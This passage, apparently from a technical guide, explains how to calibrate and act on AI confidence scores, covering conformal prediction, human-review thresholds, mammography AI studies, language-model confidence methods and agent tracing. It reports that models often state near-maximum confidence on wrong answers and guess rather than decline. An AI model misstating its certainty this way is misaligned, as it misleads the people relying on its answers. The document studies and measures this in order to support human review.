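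Zhong and colleagues repaired most of the shortfalls by reusing data across several rounds of training, which gives each group more calibration cases, and by preventing any group's interval from being narrower than the common one. Coverage for the patients with severe symptoms rose to 90%, but their intervals were about twice as wide. A company may also be unable to calibrate by group if it is not allowed to collect the relevant personal data. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) used randomised groups in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, and report smaller differences in coverage without larger prediction sets.

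Drift, a gradual change in the data, breaks the guarantee because old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) calculates how bad this could get for a method that scores each case with the model as it stood before the case arrived:

$$P(\text{covered})\;\ge\;1-2\alpha-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the most that the probability of any event can differ between old case $i$'s distribution and the new one. With a 90% target and an average difference of 0.05, the formula guarantees only 70% coverage, though actual coverage may be much higher.

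If engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Otherwise, they can give more weight to recent cases, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. Both approaches depend on choosing suitable weights.

Another approach adjusts the accepted error rate after each result. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting system for sensor networks, uses a rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021:

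$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes therefore balance one miss, and the long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data. The cost is wider intervals when the forecasts get worse, and coverage can still be poor for a while after a sudden change. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) deals with sudden changes by comparing coverage across blocks of time and starting afresh when the differences become too large.

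These rules suit forecasts whose results arrive within hours, but a lender that waits a year to learn who defaulted would be correcting for last year's conditions.

### Choosing which cases a person reviews

A confidence score becomes useful when the service acts on it. Suppose an error in an automated answer costs the insurer 50 and a review by a person costs 5. An answer with confidence $p$ has an expected error cost of $50(1-p)$, which exceeds the cost of a review when $p$ is below 0.9. The service should therefore pass cases below 0.9 to a person.

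This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. The 60 claims that the classifier scored at 0.9 would go through automatically, and the 12 errors among them would cost 600. Reviewing all 60 would cost 300. The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they make the same error in 2% of cases, each review costs 6 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.88.

Different kinds of error often have different costs. If approving a borrower who defaults costs a lender 40 and refusing one who would have repaid costs 10, then without reviews the lender should refuse applicants whose default risk is above 20%. If a review costs 5, the lender should approve automatically below 12.5%, refuse automatically above 50% and review everyone in between. The applicant with a 25% risk from section 1 would then go to a loan officer instead of being refused automatically.

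Engineers can compare thresholds by sorting past cases by confidence and counting the errors among those above each one. For 1,000 claims with an error cost of 50 and a review cost of 5, the results might be:

| Confidence needed for automation | Automated | Errors | Error rate | Reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 600 | 3,200 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 400 | 2,500 |
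| 0.90 | 750 | 22 | 2.9% | 250 | 2,350 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 52 | 5.8% | 100 | 3,100 |
| None | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% | 0 | 4,600 |

The error-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage, which here means the share of cases automated, not how often a prediction set contains the truth. If the curve is nearly flat, the score is bad at picking out errors, and no threshold will help much.

The cheapest threshold requires 250 reviews. If the handlers have time for only 100, the insurer must lower it to 0.70 and accept 30 more errors. This raises the total cost by 750, so the extra reviewing time would be worth that much. When claims differ in value, confidence alone is a poor guide to which ones the handlers should see. If an error costs the full amount of the claim, the expected loss is $1,000 for a $20,000 claim at 0.95 but only $90 for a $300 claim at 0.70.

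A fixed threshold can also overwhelm reviewers. If a storm triples the number of claims, the same threshold sends reviewers 750 of them, or more if the model was trained on few examples of storm damage. The insurer should decide beforehand whether to let claims wait or lower the threshold, since lowering it lets more errors through when the scores are least reliable.

### Late and missing outcomes

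To check its scores, a company needs to know which answers were right, and using the scores to decide cases makes that harder to find out. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An insurer's handlers correct mistakes in the claims they review, but mistakes in automated claims may go unnoticed. If the insurer refitted its calibrator on reviewed claims alone, it would have no data on the claims whose high scores let them skip review.

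Checking a random sample of automated cases addresses this. If the insurer automates 750 of every 1,000 claims and has handlers check 2% of those, they will have checked 300 after 20,000 claims. With a true error rate of 2.9%, the sample would contain about nine errors, and the insurer could estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. A useful estimate for each kind of claim would take much longer. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of applicants just above its risk threshold, though it would lose money on some of them.

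While they wait for outcomes, engineers can monitor the average confidence, the share of cases sent for review and the size of prediction sets. A jump in any of these suggests that the incoming cases have changed. But engineers can't use these figures, or the average attributions in section 4, to detect that the same kinds of borrowers have started to default more often.

### Results from breast cancer screening

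Breast screening is one of the best-tested uses of this approach. In Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 99% of the women have no cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the AI system Vara at 12 screening sites, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Vara tags the least suspicious examinations as normal, warns radiologists who are about to clear a highly suspicious one, and does neither for the rest.

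The developers used older examinations to choose thresholds that would tag about 60% as normal and trigger a warning for 1.5%. They did not weigh the consequences of different errors. In the study, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%, so the thresholds carried over fairly well. This approach needs a good ranking of cases but not calibrated probabilities.

Radiologists who used the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the 262,055 examinations tagged as normal, 45 turned out to show cancer, about 1 in 5,800.

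Those 45 include only the cancers that radiologists found anyway, because they still read every examination. Cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed would appear later, and the study followed some women for as little as 200 days. The radiologists also chose when to use the system, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

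Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI and followed them for two years. In the AI group, the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

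Neither study let the AI clear a woman by itself. A Spanish trial came closer. It compared standard reading by two radiologists with a procedure in which the AI alone cleared low-risk examinations and assisted radiologists with the rest, using both on the same 31,301 women. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI procedure reduced radiologists' reading by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. But it recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's test of whether its recall rate was no worse than that of standard reading. Because every woman also had the standard reading, the trial did not test what happens when no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations.

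Deciding how much reading to automate means choosing a point on the error-coverage curve. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two ways of letting AI replace the second reader. One cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had found, while the other cut it by 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too small to show which is safer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, in which the threshold would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

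## Confidence scores for language models and agents

Researchers can eventually mark each prediction about a mammogram right or wrong, because the woman either has breast cancer or does not. The insurance assistant, however, writes paragraphs, and many different paragraphs could be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that standard calibration measures need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. Correctness is easy to judge in multiple-choice tests and calculations, but researchers have not settled how to define correctness or confidence for open-ended text.

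### When many wordings are right

An insurer can avoid much of this difficulty by scoring decisions instead of paragraphs. A draft might state that the policy covers a burst pipe, set the payment at $2,400 and cite clause 12. It could be right that the pipe is covered but wrong about the amount, so a single confidence score for the whole draft would be hard to interpret. If the assistant fills in separate fields for the verdict, amount and clause before it writes the letter, each field can have its own score, and a claims handler can mark each one right or wrong.

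A language model assigns a probability to every sentence it writes, the product of its tokens' probabilities, but this is the probability of writing exactly those words. Suppose the model would write "The policy covers this damage" 40% of the time, "Yes, this is covered" 30%, "Burst pipes are insured" 20%, and a refusal 10%. No sentence has a probability above 0.4, although the three that mean the damage is covered have a total probability of 0.9. Even the 0.9 measures only how often the model would give that answer. A false statement can be very probable if the training data or the supplied documents contain an error.

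Longer sentences also get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a sentence of 20 tokens gets 0.36 and one of 40 tokens gets 0.13. Researchers often correct for length by taking $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the sentence's probability and $T$ its number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it is 0.95 for both sentences. The mean can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token with the payment amount has 0.30, the mean is still 0.93.

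### Four sources of a score

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An open model, or a provider that returns them | Almost none | They depend on wording, and training a model as an assistant makes them less reliable |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | A few tokens | The number is nearly always high |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Text output only | A full answer for each repeat, plus comparing their meanings | The model makes the same mistake every time |
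| Probe on internal activations | The model's internal values | Very little per answer, but training needs labelled cases | It may not work on new kinds of question or a new model version |

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single choice. An insurer could ask the model for one word ("covered", "excluded" or "unclear") and read off its probability, which avoids the problem of different wordings. This works less well if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may already have determined the answer and pushed its probability close to 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but become less so after the later training that turns them into assistants.

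Many companies can't get token probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting models to decline questions. They could test a method based on token probabilities only on the open Llama 3 8B, because the commercial interfaces they used did not provide the probabilities for their other two models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An insurer should send a test request to the exact model it plans to use, because one model from a provider may return token probabilities when another does not.

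### What stated confidence measures

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models, sampling ten answers to each of many maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high scores.

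A recalibrator can lower all these numbers, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both have the same score. Researchers measure that separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several scores for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the spread of the model's probabilities for its first token, and 0.805 for a probe. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, but 57.2% of all its answers were correct.

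It is tempting to conclude that a model just makes up a number when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found otherwise in a study published in March. They showed the larger Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to choose a confidence category. They then intervened in its internal values:

1. They changed the values at the line break straight after the answer, before the model had read that it would have to give a rating. The stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The same kind of change one token later had no effect.
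2. They copied the values at that line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. Confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
3. Using a shorter prompt, they stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer when it produced its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. When they blocked the line break instead, about 21% changed.

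The model therefore seems to assess its answer while producing it and to retrieve that assessment later. The assessment also reflects more than token probabilities, which explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The internal values after the answer explained 38%, and their share was about 75% in another analysis in the paper.

A richer assessment isn't necessarily more accurate. In this study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for length-adjusted token probabilities. Most of the experiments suppressed written reasoning, but a smaller set with a reasoning model gave broadly similar results.

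### Agreement between repeated answers

If the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, its answers will tend to vary more when it is unsure. Simply comparing the texts would treat every rewording as a disagreement. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping the answers by meaning first and then calculating semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Suppose the insurance assistant gives these five answers about the burst pipe:

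| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "The policy covers this damage." | A |
| "Yes, burst pipes are insured." | A |
| "The claim is covered." | A |
| "Not covered, because this was a slow leak." | B |
| "Covered only if someone was living in the house." | C |

A second model can do the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other. "The claim is covered" does not follow from "covered only if someone was living in the house", so those two belong in different groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

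$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.2\ln0.2+0.2\ln0.2)\approx0.95$$

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and $\ln5$, or about 1.61, if all five had different meanings. Without grouping, it would also be $\ln5$ here, because no two texts are identical. A more precise version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but counting answers works even when the interface doesn't return them.

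The 0.95 is an entropy, not a probability of being right, so the insurer still has to compare entropy with accuracy on past claims. The score is also coarse, because five answers can produce only seven entropy values. Nor can entropy detect a mistake that all five answers share. If the search step supplies last year's policy wording each time, the model may wrongly refuse the claim all five times, which gives an entropy of 0.

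Some published results make repeated sampling look better than it can be in use. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but the confidence score behind that result is based on how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key. A live service doesn't have the answer key, so it can only count how many samples agree.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal values to predict whether the model's answer is right. Cacioli trained probes on 2,000 trivia questions in six setups, using values from different layers and tokens. Their AUROC on new questions ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, and the 0.805 above came from the setup Cacioli designated as the main one. An engineer who tried all six and reported only the best result would overstate how well that probe would do on new cases, unless they confirmed the choice on a separate set of questions.

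The training and test questions came from the same collection, so these results don't show that a probe trained on trivia would work on insurance claims. An insurer would need its own labelled claims, and new ones whenever it changed models. But each score takes almost no computation, so a company that runs an open model on many similar cases has good reason to try a probe.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

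Standard training does little to reward models for expressing uncertainty. Many benchmarks give zero points both for "I don't know" and for a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Developers also seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

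One remedy is to reward the stated number as well as the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward. A common reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one at 0.9 loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 0.1 loses only 0.01. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c=p$. The model does best by stating the true probability.

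Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that is algebraically the same. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8% would have scored 0.23, so the model had also learned to give correct answers higher confidence, on average, than wrong ones.

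Wang and colleagues show why this training often stalls. Reinforcement learning can evaluate only the confidence values that the model states. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward, training adjusts the model's internal score for that value by $\pi_i(u_i-J)$. A value that the model states 1% of the time therefore gets an adjustment of at most 0.01, however high its expected reward.

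Their solution is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidence values first. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and the target for an attempt is halfway between the overall success rate and that attempt's own result. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, correct ones get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The examples include every target value equally often, and the model learns the reasoning only from correct attempts. The table shows the calibration error of Qwen3-8B, an open model, after different kinds of training on maths problems:

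| Training | Maths | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibrated confidence | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| Examples first, then the same combined reward | 0.086 | 0.182 |

Cacioli's experiment failed at first for a similar reason. Cacioli trained the model to state how often its own answers were right, but a filter removed the questions that the model usually got wrong. Almost all the remaining targets were high, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. With those questions restored, the AUROC rose to 0.774. However, the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and only 77% of the answers it marked 95% were right. Its accuracy on trivia also dropped by 7.5 percentage points.

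*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The target for the first statement is the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the target for the second is whether that answer was right. For a model with 7 billion parameters, calibration error on maths problems was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best alternative and 0.211 for a model trained only to answer correctly. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.022. An alternative reached 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, so its confidence scores gave users almost no help in choosing which answers to check. The researchers used the same maths problems to choose which version of each model to report, which may make these figures slightly optimistic.

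The improvement did not fully carry over to unfamiliar questions. On a set of obscure factual questions, both models answered only about 5% correctly, and the calibration error was still 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one. An insurer that buys a model with this kind of training should still check the model's confidence scores on insurance claims.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures what models do when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

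$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong, gets 3 partly right and declines 12, its rate is 15/30, or 50%. The denominator is the 30 questions it did not answer fully correctly, so the rate is higher than the share of all 100 questions it got wrong, which is 15%.

Rates differed greatly among leading models in autumn 2026. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

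A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong, which implies a rate of roughly 57%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern when the benchmark began, with GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, and a rate of 81%.

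The rate can also change quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In October it removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's models had become worse.

These figures give an insurer a reason to test whether a model will decline to answer. They can't supply a confidence score for a claim, because the benchmark tests recall of facts, while the assistant mostly reads documents. The benchmark's net score, which Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Given the costs in section 7, however, the insurer wants the assistant to hand over any case where that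 chance is below 90%.

A company can put its own scoring rule for answers in the prompt. Zong and colleagues told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Answering then has the higher expected score only if $p-(1-p)>0.4$, or $p>0.7$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. They also asked for a confidence score and added general principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions about little-known facts and got 53% of those wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong.

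If the model had applied the 0.7 rule with calibrated confidence, fewer than 30% of those answers would have been wrong. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number gave a slightly lower error rate, 32%. The prompt did better than this ranking on the other two models, but an insurer that needs a definite threshold should still set it in ordinary software, where the insurer can check and change it.

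### Scoring a run with many steps

An agent reaches its final answer through a series of steps. Multiplying the steps' confidence scores gives the chance that the answer is right only if each score is the chance that the step is right given that all the earlier ones were, and if any single error ruins the answer. Under those conditions, ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60. If 0.95 is instead each step's average accuracy, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two errors occur in the same run, to 0.95, if all ten steps always fail together. Errors often occur together, for example when several steps rely on the same wrong document.

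Agents can also recover from errors. Suppose a search finds the right policy 80% of the time, and a later check catches half of the failures and repeats the search successfully. The agent then ends up with the right policy 90% of the time. The result can also be useless even when every step is correct, for example if the agent correctly works out the excess when the customer asked whether the damage was covered.

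Early errors are dangerous because later steps can look fine. Suppose the assistant classifies the burst pipe as a slow leak, searches for rules about slow leaks, finds a real exclusion and applies it correctly. The final step may have a confidence of 0.97, because the refusal does follow from the exclusion. If the classification is right 80% of the time and a wrong classification always leads to a wrong decision, the run is right only about 78% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that checking calibration only on final answers misses such internal mistakes. They also warn that models sometimes take actions they give a very low probability. One such action would barely change an average over thousands of steps, even if it closed a customer's account.

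The closest experiments concern doubt within a single piece of reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Wrong answers without the marker lost the most points, and correct answers without it earned the most. A system that used the marker and a probe to trigger a document search caught 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. About 83% of its triggers were on wrong answers, but most of the model's answers in these tests were wrong, so even random triggers would often have been justified.

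There is much less evidence on whole runs with tools. In the airline test from section 1, a second model's flags helped to tell successful runs from failed ones, but 50 runs were too few to show whether a probability based on those flags was calibrated. Finlay and colleagues leave tool use and longer interactions to future work. For now, a company has to score the entire run, decide what counts as success, and measure success on its own cases.

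### A design for the insurance assistant

The insurer can start by having the assistant record a verdict of "pay", "refuse" or "unclear" for each claim, with the amount and clause in separate fields. The verdict's score is the number of runs, out of five, that agree on it. Each run should repeat the classification and the search as well as the final answer, because five answers based on the same faulty search could all be wrong in the same way. The repeats must use read-only tools so that they don't send duplicate letters.

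Next, claims handlers decide several hundred claims without seeing the assistant's verdicts, which might otherwise influence them. For 600 claims, the results might be:

| Agreement and verdict | Claims | Assistant right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5, pay | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| 5 of 5, refuse | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 110 | 88 | 80% |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | 90 | 48 | 53% |

The insurer uses the measured accuracy in each row as the confidence score for new claims in that row. With so few groups, it doesn't need a more complicated calibrator. At a threshold of 0.90, only unanimous decisions to pay qualify for quick approval, and a handler examines all other claims in full. If the insurer had grouped all unanimous verdicts together, their measured accuracy would have been 93%, and the less reliable unanimous refusals would also have passed the threshold.

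If the insurer wants finer distinctions, it can combine agreement with stated confidence:

$$q=\sigma(a+b\,s+d\,t)$$

Here $s$ is the share of runs that agree, $t$ is the average stated confidence in log-odds, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The insurer fits $a$, $b$ and $d$ on some of the labelled claims and keeps the formula only if its Brier score on the rest is better than the simple table's. The amount needs its own confidence score, since five runs can reach the same decision to pay but give different amounts.

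Only unanimous verdicts across the five runs qualify, so the assistant can stop at the first disagreement and pass the claim to a handler.

Some cases should go to a handler whatever the score. Runs can agree even when they all use the wrong version of the policy wording, but ordinary software can check the version against the date of the damage and reject the draft. When the assistant is in doubt, what it should do next depends on the reason. If the runs disagree because the customer didn't say when the leak began, the assistant should ask. If a policy schedule is missing, it should search again. If it has all the facts and documents and the runs still disagree about what a clause means, the handler should decide.

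The insurer has to repeat the exercise when it changes the model, the prompt or the search system. Between repeats, handlers should fully check a random sample of the quick approvals, as in section 7.

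## Tracing the steps of an AI pipeline

When one of these checks finds a wrong decision, an engineer has to find the step that caused it. Several programs handle each claim, often on different machines, and each program keeps its own log. If twenty claims arrive in the same minute, the line "returned 2 documents" in the search program's log doesn't show which claim the documents were for. Tracing solves this by giving each request an identifier that every program records in its log.

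### Spans, parents and identifiers

A trace is the linked record of all the steps taken to handle one request. It consists of spans, one for each step. A program opens a span when it begins a step and closes it when the step ends. Each span contains:

- the trace identifier, which is the same for every step of the request
- the span's own identifier, and that of its parent, the step that started it
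- a name, a start time and an end time
- a status, which shows whether the step ended in an error
- attributes, which are named values such as the model used or the number of tokens

The first span, called the root, has no parent. Programs send their finished spans to a central store in any order. The store groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent links to rebuild the tree of steps.

This works only if each program passes the identifiers on to the next. The usual way is a short line called `traceparent`, a standard from the web standards body W3C, which travels with the request:

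`00-a3f1c09e5d7b42e68b0d4c2f9e17a650-c40e9b72d1f3a586-01`

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the sender's current span, and a flag that shows whether the sender is recording this trace. The receiving program keeps the trace identifier, records the sender's span as its parent, and creates a new identifier for its own span.

Most tracing libraries add this line to ordinary web requests automatically, but other connections must be set up separately. For example, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs the agent as a separate process and passes the line in an environment variable (a named setting the program reads at startup). The agent can pass the line on to the shell commands it runs, so a script's spans appear under the tool call that launched it. If any program in the chain fails to pass the line on, the next one starts a new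 trace, and the store shows two unrelated traces for a single claim.

### One claim, step by step

The burst-pipe claim shows what a trace contains. The pipe burst on 14 March 2026, when the insurer's 2026 policy wording was already in force. The assistant refused the claim because of an exclusion that appears only in the 2025 wording, and a handler approved the refusal. The trace has eight spans, all with the same trace identifier. Letters stand for span identifiers, and times are in seconds after the request arrived.

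| Span | Parent | Step | Time | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Handle request | 0.0–9.9 | Claim number; date of damage; software version |
| B | A | Run agent | 0.1–9.6 | Agent name and version; conversation identifier |
| C | B | Retrieval | 0.2–0.6 | Document collection; passages returned: 2025 policy wording, handbook page |
| D | B | Model call | 0.7–3.1 | Provider; model requested; model that answered; temperature; 6,200 tokens in, 60 out; stopped to call a tool |
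| E | B | Tool call | 3.2–3.6 | Tool: claim history; identifier of the call |
| F | B | Model call | 3.7–9.5 | As for D, but 6,900 tokens in, 420 out; stopped because the draft was finished |
| G | A | Rule check | 9.7–9.8 | Version of the rules; checks run: cited clause exists, amount within limit; result: pass |
| H | A | Human approval | 1,471–1,511 | Handler; version of the draft shown; decision: approve; edits: none |

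An engineer trying to speed up the assistant would look at span F, which takes more than half of the first ten seconds. An engineer investigating the refusal would work backwards. The handler approved the draft without edits, and the rule check passed it because none of the rules compared the wording with the date of the damage. The model wrote the refusal in span F using the passages that span C had returned, one of which came from the wrong year. So the search step needs a date filter, and the rule check needs another rule.

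None of the eight steps ended in an error or was unusually slow. The only sign of the fault is the document version in span C, which is there only because the insurer's engineers chose to record it.

The approval happens more than 24 minutes after the draft is ready. If the assistant kept a span open that long, a restart of its machine would lose the span, because programs send a span only when it ends. The insurer instead stores the `traceparent` line with the draft in the handler's queue. The approval program opens span H when the handler opens the draft, so H starts long after its parent has ended.

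An approval span should also show who or what gave the approval, because a single field reading "approved" would not show an auditor whether a person had looked at the action. In Anthropic's service for hosted agents, an approval event contains "allow" or "deny" and the identifier of the tool call awaiting approval. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for the company's Cowork agent, distinguishes actions the user approved, actions the user rejected and actions that went ahead under existing permissions.

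A parent link means that one step started another, not that the first step's content determined the second's. The trace shows that the handbook page was in the model's input, and the removal methods in section 6 can test whether the page affected the refusal.

### OpenTelemetry and OpenInference

Traces from different programs are easier to combine if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common trace format and software to collect traces. Its semantic conventions are agreed lists of span and attribute names. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations for generative AI. Four appear in the insurance trace: `invoke_agent` for span B, `retrieval` for C, `chat` for D and F, and `execute_tool` for E. The others cover creating an agent, computing embeddings, completing a text and generating content in several media.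 None of the eight covers a rule check or a human approval, so the insurer has to choose its own names for spans G and H.

A model-call span must include the operation and the provider. It should also include the requested model, if available, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the exact model that generated the response. An auditor needs the exact model because a provider may let customers request a general name such as "gpt-4" and respond with a dated version.

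OpenInference is a rival set of names from Arize AI, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. It covers much of the same ground:

| | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step | `gen_ai.operation.name`, such as `chat` or `execute_tool` | `openinference.span.kind`, such as `LLM` or `TOOL` |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | `llm.model_name` |
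| Tokens in the input | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` |
| Text of prompts and responses | Off unless the user switches it on | On unless the user hides it |

The last row matters most for an insurer. By default, OpenInference stores customers' messages, but OpenTelemetry's own tools leave them out, so a team that keeps OpenTelemetry's defaults will have no text to look at after a failure.

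OpenInference exists partly because OpenTelemetry's conventions came late. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), several projects invented their own names in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry had usable ones, and OpenTelemetry's conventions became detailed enough for agents only in mid-2025. Groves complains that OpenInference's adapter replaces the `gen_ai` names in incoming spans with its own, so the result works only with a store that understands OpenInference. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which competes with Arize, and calls the slides' ranking of tools personal, but anyone can check the complaint by looking at the spans the adapter produces.

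OpenTelemetry's own pages listed its generative AI conventions as "Development" in April 2026, meaning that names can still change. Groves reported the same status in May, but accounts differ on whether the conventions are stable. On the page for model calls, only three general attributes are stable: error type, server address and server port. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in 2026, so teams should check their status there.

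Two versions of the names are in use. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells makers of older tools to keep sending the old names by default and to offer the new ones as an option. Groves warns that if a dashboard looks for the new name of the token count and the tool sends the old one, the dashboard shows zero and no error message. There is also little agreement on which attribute identifies the user. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a commercial product that collects agent traces, lists seven attribute names that might hold the user's identity.

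Engineers can catch these mismatches by inspecting a few raw spans or by running Weaver, OpenTelemetry's program for checking spans against the conventions. Adapting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work while Weaver checks their output and engineers review it.

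### Recording the text

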